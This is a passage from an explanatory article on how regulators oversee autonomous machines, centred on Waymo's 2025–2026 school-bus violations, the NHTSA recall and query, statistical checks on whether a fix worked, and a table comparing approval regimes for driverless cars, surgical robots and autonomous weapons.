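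In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill is still pending. Until Congress or NHTSA acts, the main federal check on a driverless car's behavior comes after the car is on the road.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how well monitoring works once cars are on the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that the company's cars were breaking traffic laws near school buses. The cars could slow or stop for a bus and then drive past it while its red lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to a Reuters report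 in Claims Journal (2026). Waymo said all its cars had corrected software by mid-November, and it filed a recall in December.

At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

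The car behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. New software for recognising buses might not have prevented this violation, though the car would not have needed to request help if it had classified what it detected with more confidence. The invented safety case also relies on a remote assistant when the car is unsure, but none of its evidence shows how often assistants answer correctly. Even 3,000 encounters without a violation might include only a few in which the car requested help.

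EU rules would make such a case easier to investigate. They require the car to record each request to a remote operator, each reply and the software version in use. Manufacturers whose cars depend on remote help must also include failures of that help in their test scenarios.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the December remedy was adequate and what caused the violations that followed, which make up most of the total. If the assistants made the mistakes, Waymo needs to change their training or what they see on their screens, or stop letting a single answer from an assistant override the car's caution. If the software was at fault, the software needs another update.

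NHTSA's query came almost a year after Waymo said it had finished the update. A company could find out much sooner whether such a fix had worked. Suppose its cars illegally passed ten buses in 5,000 encounters before an update meant to prevent nine in ten violations. The company should then expect one violation in the next 5,000 encounters. If the update worked as intended, the Poisson formula gives only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of six or more, so six violations would be strong evidence that the update had not worked as intended. A large fleet might have 5,000 encounters within weeks.

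For the same reason, the real figures are hard to interpret without the number of encounters, which NHTSA can request from Waymo. Twenty-five violations would be alarming in 5,000 encounters but much less so in 500,000. The violations rarely appear in federal crash reports, and in Austin and Atlanta the schools supplied the evidence.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's violations are consistent with its excellent crash record, because even a failure that most parents would consider intolerable would barely change that record. Its cars had 183 injury crashes by the end of June 2026, 82% fewer than human drivers would have had. If they had also injured ten children at school buses, the total would have been 193 and the reduction 81%.

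An average can therefore support the claim that the cars injure fewer people overall, but a claim about school buses needs its own indicator. Regulators need to consider both, because they would miss the school bus problem if they looked only at the average, and might ban a car that prevents many injuries if they looked only at the violations.

Suspending the whole fleet could lead to many more injury crashes. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, and at the benchmark rate human drivers would have about 155 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over that distance. Even if human drivers took over only a fraction of those miles, there would be dozens more crashes. Keeping the cars off streets with school buses at the start and end of the school day would remove most of the danger and lead to far fewer extra crashes than a full suspension. A regulator could lift this restriction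 once the company had shown, over enough encounters with school buses, that its cars stop and stay stopped.

UN delegates also face the question of which failures make a vehicle unreasonably dangerous. SAE International proposed in May 2026 that the guidance should count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would keep authorities from treating every minor error as a safety defect. But severity should include the harm a failure could easily have caused, not only actual injuries. Otherwise, an authority might have to wait until a car hit a child before acting on a long series of violations.

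### Who decides

The school-bus case involves a manufacturer, a regulator, schools and an accident investigator, most of them independent of one another. Surgical robots have fewer outside observers, because mostly only the people who work in an operating theatre see what happens there. The armed forces often set the requirements for autonomous weapons, approve them, use them and investigate their accidents.

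| Machine | Who decides | Main evidence | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in the EU | A national approval authority | The manufacturer's safety argument, an audit of its safety management, and tests | Reports from the manufacturer on vehicles in use |
| Driverless cars in Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The approval authority, then the government for authorisation as self-driving | A safety case under the UN rules and the statement of safety principles | Incident inspectors; penalties and suspension of authorisation |
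| Driverless cars in the US | The manufacturer for federal standards; states for permission to operate | Equipment tests, with no federal test of driving behaviour yet | Crash reports, NHTSA investigations and recalls |
| Surgical robots in the US | The FDA | Usually similarity to a device already on sale | Incident reports and recalls |
| Surgical robots in the EU | A notified body | A clinical evaluation and technical documents | Monitoring and incident reports by the manufacturer |
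| Autonomous weapons in the US | The military, with review by senior officials for many types | Realistic tests and a legal review | Military investigations, often classified |
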